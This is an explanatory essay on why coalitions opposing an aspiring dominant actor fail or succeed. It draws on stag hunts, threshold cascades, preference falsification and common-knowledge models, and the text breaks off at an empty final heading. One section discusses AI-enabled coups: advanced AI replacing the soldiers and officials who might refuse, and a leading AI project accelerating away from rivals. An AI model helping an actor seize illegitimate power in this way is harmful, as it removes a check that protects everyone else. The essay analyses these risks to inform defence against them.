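# Common knowledge and cascade thresholds in coalitions against an aspiring dominant actor

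## Why might people who all oppose a power grab still fail to act?

An aspiring dominant actor is a person, company or state that is gaining so much power that the others could soon be unable to stop it, even together. The coalition against it consists of those who would have to act together to stop it, even if they have never agreed to do so or spoken to one another. Its members may all dislike what is happening and be strong enough together to prevent it, yet still do nothing. Economists, political scientists and philosophers have long studied such failures in rebellions, alliances and bank runs. Some result from fear or indifference, but others occur because people who are willing to act are unsure whether the rest will join them.

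South Korea came close to such a failure on December 3, 2024, when President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on late-night television. Heavily armed soldiers and police blockaded the National Assembly (Kim 2026, *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*). The coalition against him included the lawmakers, none of whom could repeal the decree alone. They broke through the blockade and voted to repeal the decree, and Yoon's cabinet had to lift it within hours. The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office the following April.

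Between 656 and 221 BC, the independent states of ancient China fought, allied and balanced against one another much as European states did between 1495 and 1815. Every bid to dominate Europe failed, but in China one state, Qin, conquered all the rest. Hui's *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics*, a 2004 comparison of the two systems, uses the Chinese outcome to challenge a common assumption in international relations that threatened states will reliably band together. States that all want to survive can instead keep their distance from the victim, declare neutrality, leave the fighting to others ("buck-passing"), join the stronger side ("bandwagoning"), appease it or submit. A state seeking domination can encourage all of this by dividing its opponents. Hui also gives weight to deception, brutality and internal reforms that make a conqueror stronger, so disunity among the victims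 is only part of the explanation.

### Free riding and coordination

A state may stay out of a war because it expects others to win without its help, or because it fears it would be fighting alone. The inaction looks the same from outside, but the two causes need different remedies.

Free riding means staying out because others will do the work. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem*, the incentive to free ride arises when what each member receives depends mainly on others' contributions, when a member loses more by contributing than they gain from it, and when one member's choice has little effect on what the others do. Volunteering to defend a country is a standard example. If enough others enlist, I am safe at home, and if too few do, my joining will not save the country. Either way I do better by staying at home, and if everyone reasons like this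 there is no army. Being told that others are certain to enlist doesn't give me a reason to join them.

In a coordination problem, a member wants to act if enough others do, and holds back only because they aren't sure the others will. Credible information about the other members may be enough to solve this problem, whereas the usual remedies for free riding are fines, rewards and conscription.

Real coalitions usually face both coordination and free-rider problems, as David Hume saw in the eighteenth century. He wrote that two neighbors can agree to drain a meadow they share, because each can easily tell what the other is thinking and knows the project will fail if he doesn't do his part. A thousand people cannot, because they have trouble coordinating, or "concert[ing] so complicated a design", and each looks for an excuse to free ride by leaving the burden to the rest. Later philosophers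 have drawn on different halves of the passage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats it as an early and explicit statement of the free-rider problem, while the philosopher Brian Skyrms treats it as a problem of trust among people who would all gain by cooperating.

### The stag hunt

*The Stag Hunt* (Skyrms, 2001) discusses a game named after a story by Rousseau. Hunters can catch a deer only if they all keep to their posts, but any of them can catch a hare alone. For a coalition, hunting the deer corresponds to resisting the aspiring dominant actor, and catching a hare to staying out.

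Suppose a coalition has two members, and each must decide whether to act without knowing what the other has decided. If both act, they succeed and each gains 4. A member who acts alone fails and loses 2. A member who stays out gets 0 whatever the other does.

| Your choice | The other acts | The other stays out |
|---|---|---|
| You act | 4 | −2 |
| You stay out | 0 | 0 |

This game has two stable outcomes (Nash equilibria), in which neither member can gain by changing course alone. If both are acting, a member's payoff falls from 4 to 0 by dropping out. If both are staying out, a member's payoff falls from 0 to minus 2 by acting alone. Both members prefer the outcome in which both act, but sharing that preference is not enough to bring it about.

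A member's best choice depends on the probability, p, that the other will act. Acting yields 4 if the other acts and −2 if not, for an average of 4p − 2(1 − p), or 6p − 2. Staying out yields 0, so acting is better when p is greater than one third. Two members may hate the prospect of domination equally, yet one who puts the chance at one in four will stay out, while one who puts it at one in two will act.

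The one-third figure is specific to these payoffs. In general, if joint success brings a gain G and acting alone brings a loss L, the required confidence is L/(G + L). If the loss rises from 2 to 12, say because lone dissenters are jailed rather than fired, the required confidence rises from one third to three quarters. It is also three quarters in Skyrms's example, where a hare is worth 3, a share of the deer 4 and a failed deer hunt nothing, so a hunter who thinks the other is equally likely to hunt either will go after the hare. An aspiring dominant actor can therefore discourage action by raising the penalty for acting alone or making members doubt each other, without convincing anyone that its rule would be good.

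Changing one payoff turns the game into a free-rider problem. Suppose the others are numerous enough to win without this member, who could then enjoy the victory without the effort, for a payoff of 5. Staying out now yields 5 rather than 4 if the others act, and 0 rather than minus 2 if they do not, so no value of p makes acting worthwhile. This is the structure of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by refusing to cooperate whatever the other does. There are mixed cases between the two games. If staying out while the others act yields 1, the required confidence that they will act rises only from one third to two fifths. If it yields 3, the required confidence is two thirds, and at 4 or more no degree of confidence is enough.

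Repetition can turn a free-rider problem into a stag hunt, in which cooperating is the best choice only if the partner also cooperates. Skyrms takes a Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player 3 and mutual defection gives each 2, while a lone defector gets 4 and the cooperating partner gets 1. He then supposes that after each round there is a 60 percent chance of another. Against a partner who cooperates until betrayed and defects from then on, a player using the same strategy can expect a total of 7.5, while a player who always defects can expect 7. Against a constant defector, the first strategy gets 4 and constant defection gets 5. A player therefore needs to be at least two-thirds confident of meeting a cooperator for cooperation to be worthwhile. States or companies that expect to deal with one another for decades may be in this position, but their incentive to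 cooperate weakens if they expect the aspiring dominant actor to win soon and end those dealings.

Trust is also harder in larger groups. Suppose that every member is needed, that each decides independently, and that a member will act only if they see at least a one-third chance that all the others will. With one partner, a member must think that partner at least one-third likely to act. With ten partners, a member must think each of them about 90 percent likely to act, and with 999 partners (Hume's thousand), 99.9 percent. This is an extreme case, since most real coalitions can spare some members, but it explains why a large group of willing people may be less able to act than a pair.

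This arithmetic doesn't explain how a group gets from "none act" to "all act". Skyrms points out that this requires each member to change her beliefs about what the others will do, and that the usual theory of rational choice doesn't explain how or why she would.

### What each member has to believe

A member of the coalition will act only if she believes that the threat is real, that the others see it, and that they will act on it. Doubt about any one of these can stop her. If she thinks the threat is exaggerated, she sees little to gain from stopping it, and the 4 in the table shrinks. If she is convinced of the threat but thinks hardly anyone agrees, she expects to act alone and get minus 2. Even if she knows that all her colleagues are as alarmed as she is, she may expect them to wait for someone else to start.

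Knowledge within a group can be private, mutual or common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) illustrates the difference with students who arrive for a class knowing that the instructor will be late. If he has told each of them separately, each has private knowledge, because she knows but has no idea whether anyone else does. The group has mutual knowledge, which means only that everyone knows, and each student may still think she is the only one. Then one student remarks aloud that the instructor told him he would be late again. This makes it common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on without end. The students already knew the instructor would be late, and learned from the remark only that the others knew too.

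Each member of a coalition may privately believe that a threat is real without believing that the others see it. A public event can supply both beliefs at once, as Yoon's broadcast did, since anyone watching could assume that the rest of the country was learning the same thing. But common knowledge of a threat isn't enough to establish whether the others will act. Two players who both know all the payoffs, and know that they both know them, can still each expect the other to stay out.

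No one can hold an endless chain of "she knows that he knows" in mind, so people seem to treat an openly witnessed event as something that everyone is aware of. In *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026) showed participants videos of two people witnessing the same event, such as security guards who see a coffee spill either in plain view of each other or while each is hidden behind a bookshelf. They asked whether the witnesses had reason to hold a belief about each other's beliefs 18 layers deep. When the event was public, 89.5 percent of participants said yes. When each witness had seen it privately, 17.5 percent still said yes, although the correct answer was no. Some people therefore mistake a private observation for a shared one, and a coalition member who makes this mistake may act against the power grab and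 find that no one joins her.

Publicity affects choices as well as beliefs. In earlier experiments that De Freitas and colleagues describe, people imagined themselves as hunters who could not talk to each other. They chose to hunt together more often when a smoke signal visible to both announced the large prey than when a series of one-way messages did. This is some evidence that publicity makes joint action more likely, but because participants faced no real danger, it is little evidence of how large the effect would be in a real power struggle.

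Even an armed majority can fail to stop a coup if its members don't know whether the others will resist. In AXRP's 2025 podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson, of the research group Forethought, imagines an army in which two thirds of the soldiers back the existing leader. If they have common knowledge of this, the remaining third cannot seize power. If they are unsure of one another, even a tenth of the army might succeed by storming the main buildings, intimidating the commanders into silence and announcing that it has won. Each loyal soldier hears nobody object and concludes that the others have switched sides. Davidson contrasts sudden military coups with slower takeovers in which an elected leader removes the checks on his own power one at a time, as happened in Venezuela. In a slow takeover, there is no obvious day when everyone can see that everyone else has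 noticed the threat.

### Why AI raises the question

People who seize power have so far needed many others to help them: soldiers to follow orders, officials to carry out policies and citizens to comply. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the AI company wants its models to behave, treats this need as a natural check on illegitimate power and warns that advanced AI could remove it by doing the work of people who might have refused. Fewer insiders would then be in a position to refuse or to warn others. Power might also accumulate faster. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson et al., 2025) raises the possibility that a leading AI project could use its own systems to speed up its research and pull away from its rivals. That would give the members of a coalition less time to find out what the others have seen and what they intend to do.

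AI may also strengthen the coalition, because many other companies, governments and individuals have capable systems. In the AXRP interview, Davidson says the strategic advantage comes from controlling powerful AI and being able to deny similar AI to opponents. Opponents who have such systems may together be stronger than the actor they fear, but each still has to judge whether enough of the others will act.

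## How do thresholds decide whether resistance spreads or stops?

The stag hunt has one outcome in which nobody acts and another in which everybody does, but it doesn't explain how a group could move from the first to the second. The sociologist Mark Granovetter described a way in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). Unlike in the stag hunt, people in his model differ in how many others must act before they will, and they decide one after another instead of all at once. Someone willing to act alone can then bring in someone who needs one other person to act first, and so on.

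A person's threshold is the number or share of others who must act before that person will. At that point, the benefits of acting begin to outweigh the drawbacks. Suppose joining a protest is worth 1 to me, being arrested would be a loss of 4, and my chance of arrest falls steadily from certainty if I am alone to zero if everyone comes. When a share r of the group is already protesting, my expected loss from arrest is 4(1 − r). I join once this is less than 1, which happens when r passes three quarters. If the penalty were 2, my threshold would be one half. A threshold therefore depends on both conviction and exposure to punishment, so a passionate employee on a precarious visa may have the same threshold as a lukewarm one with a secure job.

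### One hundred people in a square

Let F(x) be the share of the group whose thresholds are x or lower. If a share r(t) is acting in one round, the people acting in the next are those whose thresholds r(t) has reached:

r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

Participation stops changing at the equilibrium, where F(r) = r. On a graph, this is where the rising curve F meets the diagonal.

Granovetter's main example is a crowd of 100 people with thresholds from 0 to 99, one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. That is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join, and the two of them are enough for the person with threshold 2. The riot grows one person at a time until all 100 have joined.

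If the person whose threshold is 1 is replaced by someone whose threshold is 2, the riot ends after the first person breaks the window, because everyone else is waiting for at least two rioters. The average threshold has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51. Granovetter remarks that newspapers would describe the original crowd as radicals and the altered one as solid citizens with a lone troublemaker among them.

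Strong feeling doesn't guarantee action either. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) imagine a group in which everyone has a threshold of 1. Its members are far keener to act than Granovetter's crowd, but none of them ever does, because nobody has a threshold of 0 and so nobody goes first.

These results also hold for less tidy numbers. Granovetter gave 100 people thresholds that follow a bell curve with an average of 25. When the thresholds cluster tightly around the average, hardly anyone is willing to start, and no more than about six people act. As the spread widens, the total rises slowly until the standard deviation reaches about 12.2, then jumps to nearly 100, even though the average is still 25. A coalition of moderately worried members may thus do nothing, while one that is equally worried on average, but includes both zealots and skeptics,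 acts almost as a whole.

Chance also affects whether resistance spreads. Suppose a potential riot draws 100 people at random from a large city where thresholds run evenly from 0 to 99 percent. The chance that nobody in the crowd has a threshold of 0 is 37 percent. The chance that exactly one person has a threshold of 0 and nobody has a threshold of 1 is another 14 percent. About half of these crowds would therefore produce one rioter or none, even though everyone would riot if the crowd matched the city's overall mix of thresholds. Similarly, one coalition can resist while a similar one does not, even if their members are equally brave and alarmed.

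### Critical mass

An equilibrium is stable if participation returns to it after a small disturbance, and unstable if participation moves further away. Suppose each of 100 people has a threshold of 30 and is free to go home. If an accident brings 20 of them into the street, the other 80 stay away, and the 20 leave because they see too few companions. If it brings 40, the other 60 follow. Zero and 100 are both stable equilibria. The tipping point near 30 is unstable. It is the critical mass, the number of people who must act before the rest will join voluntarily. On the graph, F crosses the diagonal from above at a stable equilibrium and from below at an unstable one.

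Granovetter adapted his thresholds from the work of the game theorist Thomas Schelling, who had used the same reasoning to explain how a neighborhood can suddenly change from one ethnic group to another. According to *Notes for a history of the critical mass model*, Schelling's main finding was that a group with a single set of preferences can have several equilibria. Granovetter asked which of these the group would reach if it started with nobody participating. This matters for a coalition because an equilibrium in which everyone resists may exist without the coalition ever reaching it.

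Critical mass may also be much smaller than the number needed to win. In the crowd where the riot stopped at one person, a second rioter would have drawn in the two people with thresholds of 2, then the person with threshold 3, and eventually everyone.

### Opposition that nobody can see

In Granovetter's model, people need only see who is acting. People living under a repressive government may not even know who is unhappy. The economist Timur Kuran built this ignorance into a model of revolution in *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989). Each person has a private preference, which they would express in a secret ballot, and a public preference, which they let others see. When social or political pressure leads someone to publicly express a view other than their private one, Kuran calls it preference falsification.

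People in the model care about how others treat them and about the discomfort of pretending. The more support a camp has, the more a person gains by siding with it openly. In a simple version, let x measure a person's private opposition to the government, from 0 for complete support to 1 for complete opposition. Let S be the share of people whom everyone expects to side openly with the opposition. Siding with a camp brings a reward equal to its share of support, and honesty adds up to half a point. Open opposition is then worth S + x/2, and open support for the government is worth (1 − S) + (1 − x)/2. A person switches to the opposition when S exceeds 3/4 − x/2, a threshold that ranges from 1/4 for the government's strongest opponents to 3/4 for its strongest supporters.

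Now suppose a scandal turns every citizen completely against the government. Every threshold falls to one quarter, but still nobody acts, because nobody else has. Kuran concludes that rising discontent can prepare a revolution but cannot start one by itself. What people risk or what they expect of one another must also change.

In France in 1789 and Iran in 1978, he argues, resistance spread largely because the rulers eased their repression. The Shah gave the press more freedom and then wavered over using force against demonstrators. In Petrograd in February 1917, the trigger was closer to coincidence. People queuing for food, 20,000 workers whose factory had locked them out, off-duty soldiers and women marching for Women's Day filled the streets on the same day. The inexperienced regiments in the capital fell apart when they met the crowds, and the monarchy was gone within four days.

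Two societies with no public opposition can differ greatly in their potential for revolution. In two of Kuran's examples, public opposition starts at zero. In the first, the tipping point is 50 percent, and opposition stabilizes at 80 percent once it passes that point. In the second, the tipping point is 20 percent, and opposition stabilizes at 100 percent. Kuran measures "revolutionary potential" as the size of the shift a revolution would bring minus the jump needed to start it, so the first society scores 0.3 and the second 0.8.

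Kuran holds that revolutions surprise even the people who make them, because people hide their private views. In September 1977, 16 months before the Shah fled, a CIA study judged his position very secure. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the movement against the Shah from exile, told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive. Lenin, speaking in Switzerland a few weeks before the monarchy fell, predicted that his own generation would die before the revolution came. All of them were well informed and had reason to judge correctly, but they couldn't know what others were hiding. An ordinary participant knows only her own private view and perhaps those of her family and friends. She can't predict even her own behavior, because it depends on what strangers will do.

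In *Now out of Never* (1991), Kuran extended the argument to the Eastern European revolutions of 1989. He argues that people who hid their dislike of their governments made those governments look invincible to everyone, including themselves. Revolutions look inevitable afterwards because grievances come into the open and people have reason to exaggerate how early they turned against the old order. In *The Inevitability of Future Revolutionary Surprises* (1995), Kuran predicts that revolutions will continue to take people by surprise.

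### Members of unequal weight

Granovetter counts everyone in a crowd equally. Kuran weights people by influence, so a lieutenant in the capital counts for more than a peasant in a remote region. Models of coalitions of states or companies need the same weighting.

Suppose a leader holds 40 percent of a system's total capability, such as military strength or computing power, and six others hold the remaining 60 percent. Each of the six will commit to opposing the leader once the others already committed hold a certain share of the total.

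| Member | Capability (%) | Threshold (%) | Total committed once it joins (%) | Total committed if its threshold rises by one point (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| B | 6 | 4 | 10 | 4 |
| C | 8 | 10 | 18 | 10 |
| D | 10 | 18 | 28 | 18 |
| E | 12 | 28 | 40 | 28 |
| F | 20 | 40 | 60 | 40 |

A resists without waiting for the others. Its 4 percent just meets B's threshold, their combined 10 percent just meets C's, and so on until all six members have joined and outweigh the leader by 60 percent to 40. If B's threshold rises from 4 percent to 5, only A resists. The leader then faces 4 percent instead of 60, although every member except B is as willing to resist as before.

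A small concession to B, such as a favorable contract or a private assurance, would damage the coalition far more than persuading F, the largest member, to stay out. Without F, the other five still assemble 40 percent and match the leader. Frightening A would do even more damage than winning over B, but a member prepared to act alone may be hard to frighten. B is willing in principle and waiting for company, so a slight change in its calculations is enough to keep it out. Winning F over as an active ally would be better for the leader than keeping it neutral, since the leader would then have 60 percent, but F can presumably demand more in return.

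If members are free to withdraw, the aspiring dominant actor could break up the coalition by getting B to leave, even after all six had joined. Once B leaves, F sees that the others have committed only 34 percent and drops out. E then sees 22 percent and leaves, followed by D and C, until A is alone again.

The coalition's best protection is slack, meaning more commitment at each step than the next member requires. Suppose F would move once 4 percent was committed. A and F would together supply 24 percent, enough to bring in C and D, and then E. B would then join even if the leader had raised its threshold to 54. The member with the most weight therefore helps the coalition most by moving early. Khomeini seems to have understood this about soldiers. He told his followers not to fire on the Shah's army and to appeal to the soldiers' hearts, even if the soldiers fired on them.

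Weight can also depend on who is watching. Granovetter imagines a man with a threshold of 50 percent in a crowd of 100 where 48 have joined. If he counted everyone equally, he would hold back. But 15 of his 20 friends there have joined, and he counts each friend twice. He therefore sees 63 out of 120, or 52.5 percent, as having joined, and he joins too. A small ally's commitment may influence a government more than a large stranger's, so the leader could not identify its B from a table of capabilities alone.

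### How randomness changes the result

Everyone in the examples so far has followed a threshold exactly. Real people sometimes act on impulse, lose their nerve or miscount. Macy and Evtushenko found that this often makes collective behavior easier to predict.

In the simulated groups, a person's chance of acting rises smoothly as participation approaches and passes their threshold. If T is the threshold and L the current level of participation, both in percent, the chance is 1/(1 + e^(0.2(T − L))). Someone whose threshold is 10 points above current participation has a 12 percent chance of acting anyway, and someone whose threshold is 10 points below it has the same chance of staying out or dropping out. Averaged over all possible gaps between threshold and participation, people deviate about 3 percent of the time from the strict rule of acting exactly when participation has reached their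 threshold.

The simulations drew 100 groups of 100 people from Granovetter's bell curve of thresholds, with an average of 25 and a standard deviation of 12.2, where small changes most affect the outcome. When people followed their thresholds strictly, about a quarter of the groups mobilized nearly everyone and the others failed. With a little randomness, all the groups reached full participation within about 25 rounds, because someone eventually joined before their threshold was met and people with higher thresholds followed. Randomness also started cascades in groups that had too few people willing to go first, and it never stopped a cascade that would have succeeded without it.

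When thresholds ran evenly from 0 to 99 except for one randomly placed gap, randomness made the groups' results more alike but did not raise average participation. Group size mattered even more. Groups of 1,000 reached full participation in about 10 rounds. After 100 rounds, results in groups of 10 were still nearly as unpredictable as under strict thresholds, because small groups have wider gaps and fewer people who might cross them.

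This finding is therefore unfavorable to a coalition of six, though randomness would still complicate the leader's plan. With B's threshold at 5 and A's 4 percent committed, the formula gives B a 45 percent chance of joining in any round, so raising the threshold by one point doesn't reliably stop B. Raising it to 25 would cut B's chance to about 1.5 percent, but C, only six points short of its threshold, would still have a 23 percent chance. With randomness, resistance that would otherwise certainly fail might spread. But this takes time, and it requires members who can act on impulse and step back without ruin. A government deciding whether to break with a much stronger power may have neither the time nor that freedom.

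### Can anyone know the thresholds beforehand?

All these examples assume thresholds that nobody has measured. In *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us* (2012), the writer Tom Slee argues against Kuran that a country full of people hiding their anger looks the same as a country full of contented people until an uprising happens, when it is too late to predict one. Slee also doubts that a "real" level of support always exists beneath people's behavior. When nearly everyone in Tripoli abandoned Muammar Gaddafi in 2011, some had perhaps been pretending for years, but others may have had mixed feelings that settled only when the situation changed.

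Granovetter accepted that thresholds are hard to measure before people act. Researchers can infer them from the order in which people joined, but using those thresholds to explain the same event is circular. He proposed learning which kinds of people have low thresholds in one place and using that to predict what will happen in another. In a 1977 dissertation, David Dozier tried this with records of when women in 23 Korean villages first adopted family planning. He estimated thresholds from the women's characteristics in 18 villages and used them to predict the outcome in the other five. When those characteristics explained less than half of the variation in thresholds, the model did worse than ordinary statistical methods. When they explained more than half, it did far better, and many predictions were close to perfect. Granovetter warned, however, that some of the characteristics could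 not have been measured in advance. The test also concerned contraception, and women had little reason to fear prison for adopting it early.

Kuran hoped that better opinion surveys might one day track hidden discontent, but he saw that publishing the results would change them. News that a government was vulnerable could start the revolution, or prompt the government to prevent it. Members of a small coalition could ask one another about their thresholds, but a member that wants the others to go first has a reason to overstate its own.

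Slee's objection is therefore strong against anyone who explains a particular revolution by thresholds inferred from that revolution. It is weaker against the general warning that small differences in a group can produce large differences in what the group does, because that follows from the arithmetic for many possible distributions of thresholds. The model is also not compatible with every possible observation. If people open umbrellas because it is raining, and not because others have, nearly all thresholds are 0 or 100 percent and the model does not explain what people do.

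Slee also questions the assumption that there is safety in numbers. Tiananmen Square did not become safer as the crowd grew, and people may join a large protest because it matters more. That motive still produces thresholds, because the benefit of joining rises with participation even if the danger doesn't fall. Danger that grows with the crowd is harder to fit into the model. Granovetter considers people who would join a riot at 50 percent participation and leave at 90 percent for fear of official reprisals. With such people in the crowd, participation may rise and fall without settling. The model also assumes that people respond to those who have already acted and do not reason about who is about to act, a simplification that the political scientist Michael Chwe criticizes.

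The omission of organizations is more serious for coalitions of companies and states. Slee complains that cascade models give little attention to institutions, shared identity and the difficulty of building trust, because these are hard to express as numbers assigned to individuals. Granovetter thought his models most promising where there is "little preexisting structure", but alliances and unionized workforces already have a lot of structure. Slee's complaint is less fair to Kuran, whose model includes an organized opposition with leaders who expose hidden discontent, change private opinions and reward those who join. The political scientist Ethan Bueno de Mesquita goes further and models a revolutionary vanguard, such as a guerrilla group, that commits public acts of violence before the population decides whether to revolt. The violence affects turnout through the information it gives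 people.

Even a very small organization could restart Granovetter's stalled crowd. Two people have a threshold of 2, and each is waiting for the other. If they promise to join together as soon as somebody breaks a window, each can count the window-breaker and the other as two participants. Both join, the person with threshold 3 follows, and so on until all 100 are acting. This works without changing anyone's threshold, provided that each of the two trusts the other to keep the promise.

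## Why is it not enough that everyone privately sees the threat?

The two people who restart Granovetter's crowd by promising to join together must each be sure the other has heard the promise. If one texts the promise and gets no reply, he doesn't know whether the other will join him. The same doubt can hold back people who all see a threat and know that the others see it.

*Rational Ritual* (Chwe, 2001) takes an example from Richard Wright's autobiographical novel *Black Boy*. A white foreman tells Wright that another Black worker, Harrison, is waiting to attack him with a knife, and tells Harrison the same about Wright. Neither man is angry, and each wants peace if the other does, but Harrison starts carrying a knife. He might keep carrying it even after learning that Wright isn't angry, because Wright may strike first if he still believes that Harrison is. Harrison therefore also needs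 to know what Wright knows about him. In the novel, the two men clear this up by talking face to face.

### Two generals and an unreliable messenger

Game theorists study this difficulty through the coordinated attack problem. Two divisions of an army are camped on hills above an enemy in a valley. They will win if the enemy is unprepared and both attack at dawn, but a division that attacks alone will lose. The first general learns that the enemy is unprepared. He can tell the second only by messenger, and the enemy may capture the messenger.

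If the messenger gets through, both generals know that the enemy is unprepared, but the first doesn't know that the second knows, so he waits for a confirmation. The second general sends one but doesn't know whether it arrived. If it didn't, the first general is still waiting and won't attack, so the second wants a confirmation of his confirmation, and so on. Whoever sent the last message never knows whether it arrived. Morris and Shin (1996) explain in *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination* that if every message may get lost and the generals insist on never attacking alone, no system of messages will allow them to attack.

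Real commanders accept some risk, but the economist Ariel Rubinstein showed in 1989 that accepting risk may not help. In his electronic mail game, two players' computers automatically confirm every message until one gets lost. Morris and Shin apply the same structure to the generals. Each general gets a payoff of 1 for a joint victory, 0 for staying put, and −M for taking part in a failed attack, where M is greater than 1. Suppose the enemy is prepared 10 percent of the time, and each message has a 1 percent chance of getting lost.

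If the second general hears nothing, there is about a 92 percent chance that the enemy is prepared and the first general had no news to send, so the second general stays put. If the first general has sent the news and heard nothing back, either his message got lost, or it arrived and the confirmation got lost. The chance that his message got lost is 1/(2 − 0.01), or 50.3 percent, and in that case the second general will not attack. The first general's chance of being joined is therefore slightly below even, and he has more to lose than to gain, so he stays put too. A second general who has sent a confirmation and heard nothing more faces the same odds, and he knows that the first general will not attack without that confirmation. The same reasoning applies at every step, so neither general attacks, however many confirmations they exchange.

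This result depends on the stakes. Each general needs to be at least M/(M + 1) confident that the other will attack, which is the stag hunt formula L/(G + L) with a gain of 1. In the first stag hunt, the required confidence was only one third. At that threshold, a general who heard nothing back could attack anyway, since there would be a 49.7 percent chance that his message had arrived. Endless doubt about the last message therefore keeps members from acting when they would lose more by acting alone than they would gain by winning. Most of the coalition may be in this position against an actor that can jail or ruin its opponents.

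More communication can make it harder to act together. Suppose the generals agree beforehand that the first will send a single message and the second will not confirm it. The first general is 99 percent sure that the message will arrive, so he attacks as long as M is below 99, and the second attacks if he receives it. When the enemy is unprepared, they attack together 99 percent of the time. The first general doesn't take silence as bad news, as he would if he expected a confirmation. A coalition may therefore achieve more with one announcement whose meaning everyone has agreed on than with a long exchange of private assurances.

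Sharing losses also helps. Morris and Shin consider a case in which a lone attack causes both generals to lose M, including the one who stayed behind. Each then needs to be only M/(2M + 1) confident that the other will attack, which is always less than one half. If M is 12, the required confidence falls from 92 percent to 48 percent. If the enemy is also unprepared 99 percent of the time, the generals can coordinate at least 87 percent of the time, however unreliable their messengers are. Allies who agree to bear part of the loss when one of them moves too early may therefore need much less confidence in one another.

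Larger coalitions can have the same problem even if they hold public meetings. *Faulty Communication* (Morris 2002) extends Rubinstein's result to more than two players who meet publicly but never all together.

### How much shared confidence is enough?

An obvious objection is that if resistance required true common knowledge, there would never be any, yet armies do attack and crowds do gather.

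In 1989, the game theorists Dov Monderer and Dov Samet proposed a weaker form of common knowledge that replaces certainty with a sufficiently high probability, p. A fact is common p-belief if everyone thinks it at least p likely, everyone thinks it at least p likely that everyone does so, and so on. For the generals, common belief at the level M/(M + 1) is enough to make a joint attack possible. Their single unconfirmed message achieves this when it arrives, because both generals are then at least 99 percent confident at every layer. With automatic confirmations, common belief never reaches even 50 percent, however many messages get through. A coalition can therefore act together despite some doubt, provided the doubt doesn't grow as its members think about what the others think.

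People can recognize common knowledge without working through the layers, as the coffee-spill experiment suggested. Chwe adds that they learn from experience which situations create it and can misjudge unfamiliar ones. For example, at a Xerox research laboratory with video links between offices, a psychologist and her colleague were both changing for jujitsu. When he covered his camera with his jacket, she could no longer see him and assumed that he couldn't see her, although her own camera was still on.

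The argument that common p-belief is enough is weaker if the coalition has many possible responses. Morris and Shin consider players who choose from a continuous range of actions and want to stay close to one another. With common knowledge of the facts, the players can always settle on the best action. With common p-belief, however close p is to 1, the only equilibrium is to do the same thing whatever the facts are. Allies may therefore find it easier to agree on whether to impose a fixed set of sanctions than to adjust the severity of sanctions to a threat that each estimates slightly differently.

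### The square and the kite

In a group of more than two, members also need to know who has been talking to whom. *Structure and Strategy in Collective Action* (Chwe 1999) models people who tell their neighbors in a network how many participants they require, and who act only if they are certain that enough others will. This number, the person's threshold, includes the person herself, so if Ann, Bob, Cat and Dan each have a threshold of three, each needs two of the others to act with her or him.

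In the square, Ann and Cat each talk with Bob and Dan, but Ann and Cat never talk to each other, and neither do Bob and Dan. Ann knows that she, Bob and Dan would all join a group of three, which would be enough. But she can't count on Bob, because he has heard only from her and Cat, and she knows nothing about Cat. If Cat would never join, Bob would know of only one willing person besides himself, and he would stay home. Ann can't rule this out, and she has the same worry about Dan, so she stays home. The other three are in the same position, so nobody acts, even though all four are willing and each knows of enough willing people.

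In the kite, Ann, Bob and Cat all talk with one another, while Dan talks only with Cat. Ann again knows that two other people are willing. She also knows that Bob and Cat have heard from each other and from her, so they too know that all three are willing. The three of them act, but Dan stays home because he has heard only from Cat. Both networks have four links, and Ann has two contacts in each, but her contacts talk to each other only in the kite.

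Chwe assumes that people report their thresholds honestly and will act together whenever it is safe for all of them to do so. His model therefore leaves out informers and the distrust that can remain among people who have common knowledge of their situation.

*Collective Action Through Common Knowledge Using A Facebook Model* (Korkmaz, Kuhlman and colleagues, 2014) gives a starker example, in which everyone is willing to act, everyone knows that everyone is willing, and still nobody acts. Five people are linked in a ring, and each will act only if at least four people, including herself, take part. They post their thresholds on their friends' Facebook walls, where friends of those friends can read them, so each learns that all the others are willing. But nobody can see whether the two people across the ring from her are friends with each other, so nobody can be sure what the others know.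 If they all knew the shape of the network, they would all act.

Ann, Bob and Cat form a clique, a group in which everyone talks with everyone else. Cliques are poor at spreading news. Chwe compares two networks of 30 people in which each person hears from three others. In the first, friends' friends tend to be friends, and after news has passed along four links, a member has heard from about a third of the group. In the second, acquaintances are scattered, and a member has heard from almost everyone after the same number of links. The scattered network is better for finding a job, but a small group who know one another's intentions may be more useful for a risky joint action than a large one whose members have only heard that many people are unhappy.

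Doug McAdam's research on Freedom Summer, the 1964 civil rights campaign in Mississippi, gives this some support. People with a close friend among the potential volunteers were much more likely to take part, whereas having an acquaintance among them made no difference. But close friends also persuade and encourage each other, and the effect of friendship disappeared once McAdam and Ronnelle Paulsen accounted for membership in religious and civil rights groups. Chwe replies that friendship and membership may both indicate belonging to a group whose willingness to take part is common knowledge. He suggests asking participants whether their friends knew each other, which would be a more direct test.

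McDonald and Korkmaz's experiment in *Common Knowledge and Collective Action on Directed Communication Networks* comes closer to isolating the effect of network shape. They put 120 people into groups of five and rewarded them for participating only if enough of their group did. When players knew the whole network, participation was highest in cliques, lower in stars (one person linked to all the others) and lowest in circles. In Chwe's simulations, however, close-knit ties help when thresholds are low, but scattered ties work better when people need many others to join them, because a handful of close friends is then too few.

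A public event can create common knowledge among strangers, as a clique does among friends. Stateville, an Illinois prison, had one building with its cells in a ring around a central guard tower. Joseph Ragen, the warden from 1936 to 1961, told visitors that the guard could see every prisoner, but every prisoner could also see when the guard's back was turned, so he posted guards elsewhere too. Chwe points out that if prisoners overpowered the guard in such a tower, each of the others would see it and know that the rest had seen it. In a prison with scattered towers, most prisoners might not notice the same incident.

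### When is watching others enough?

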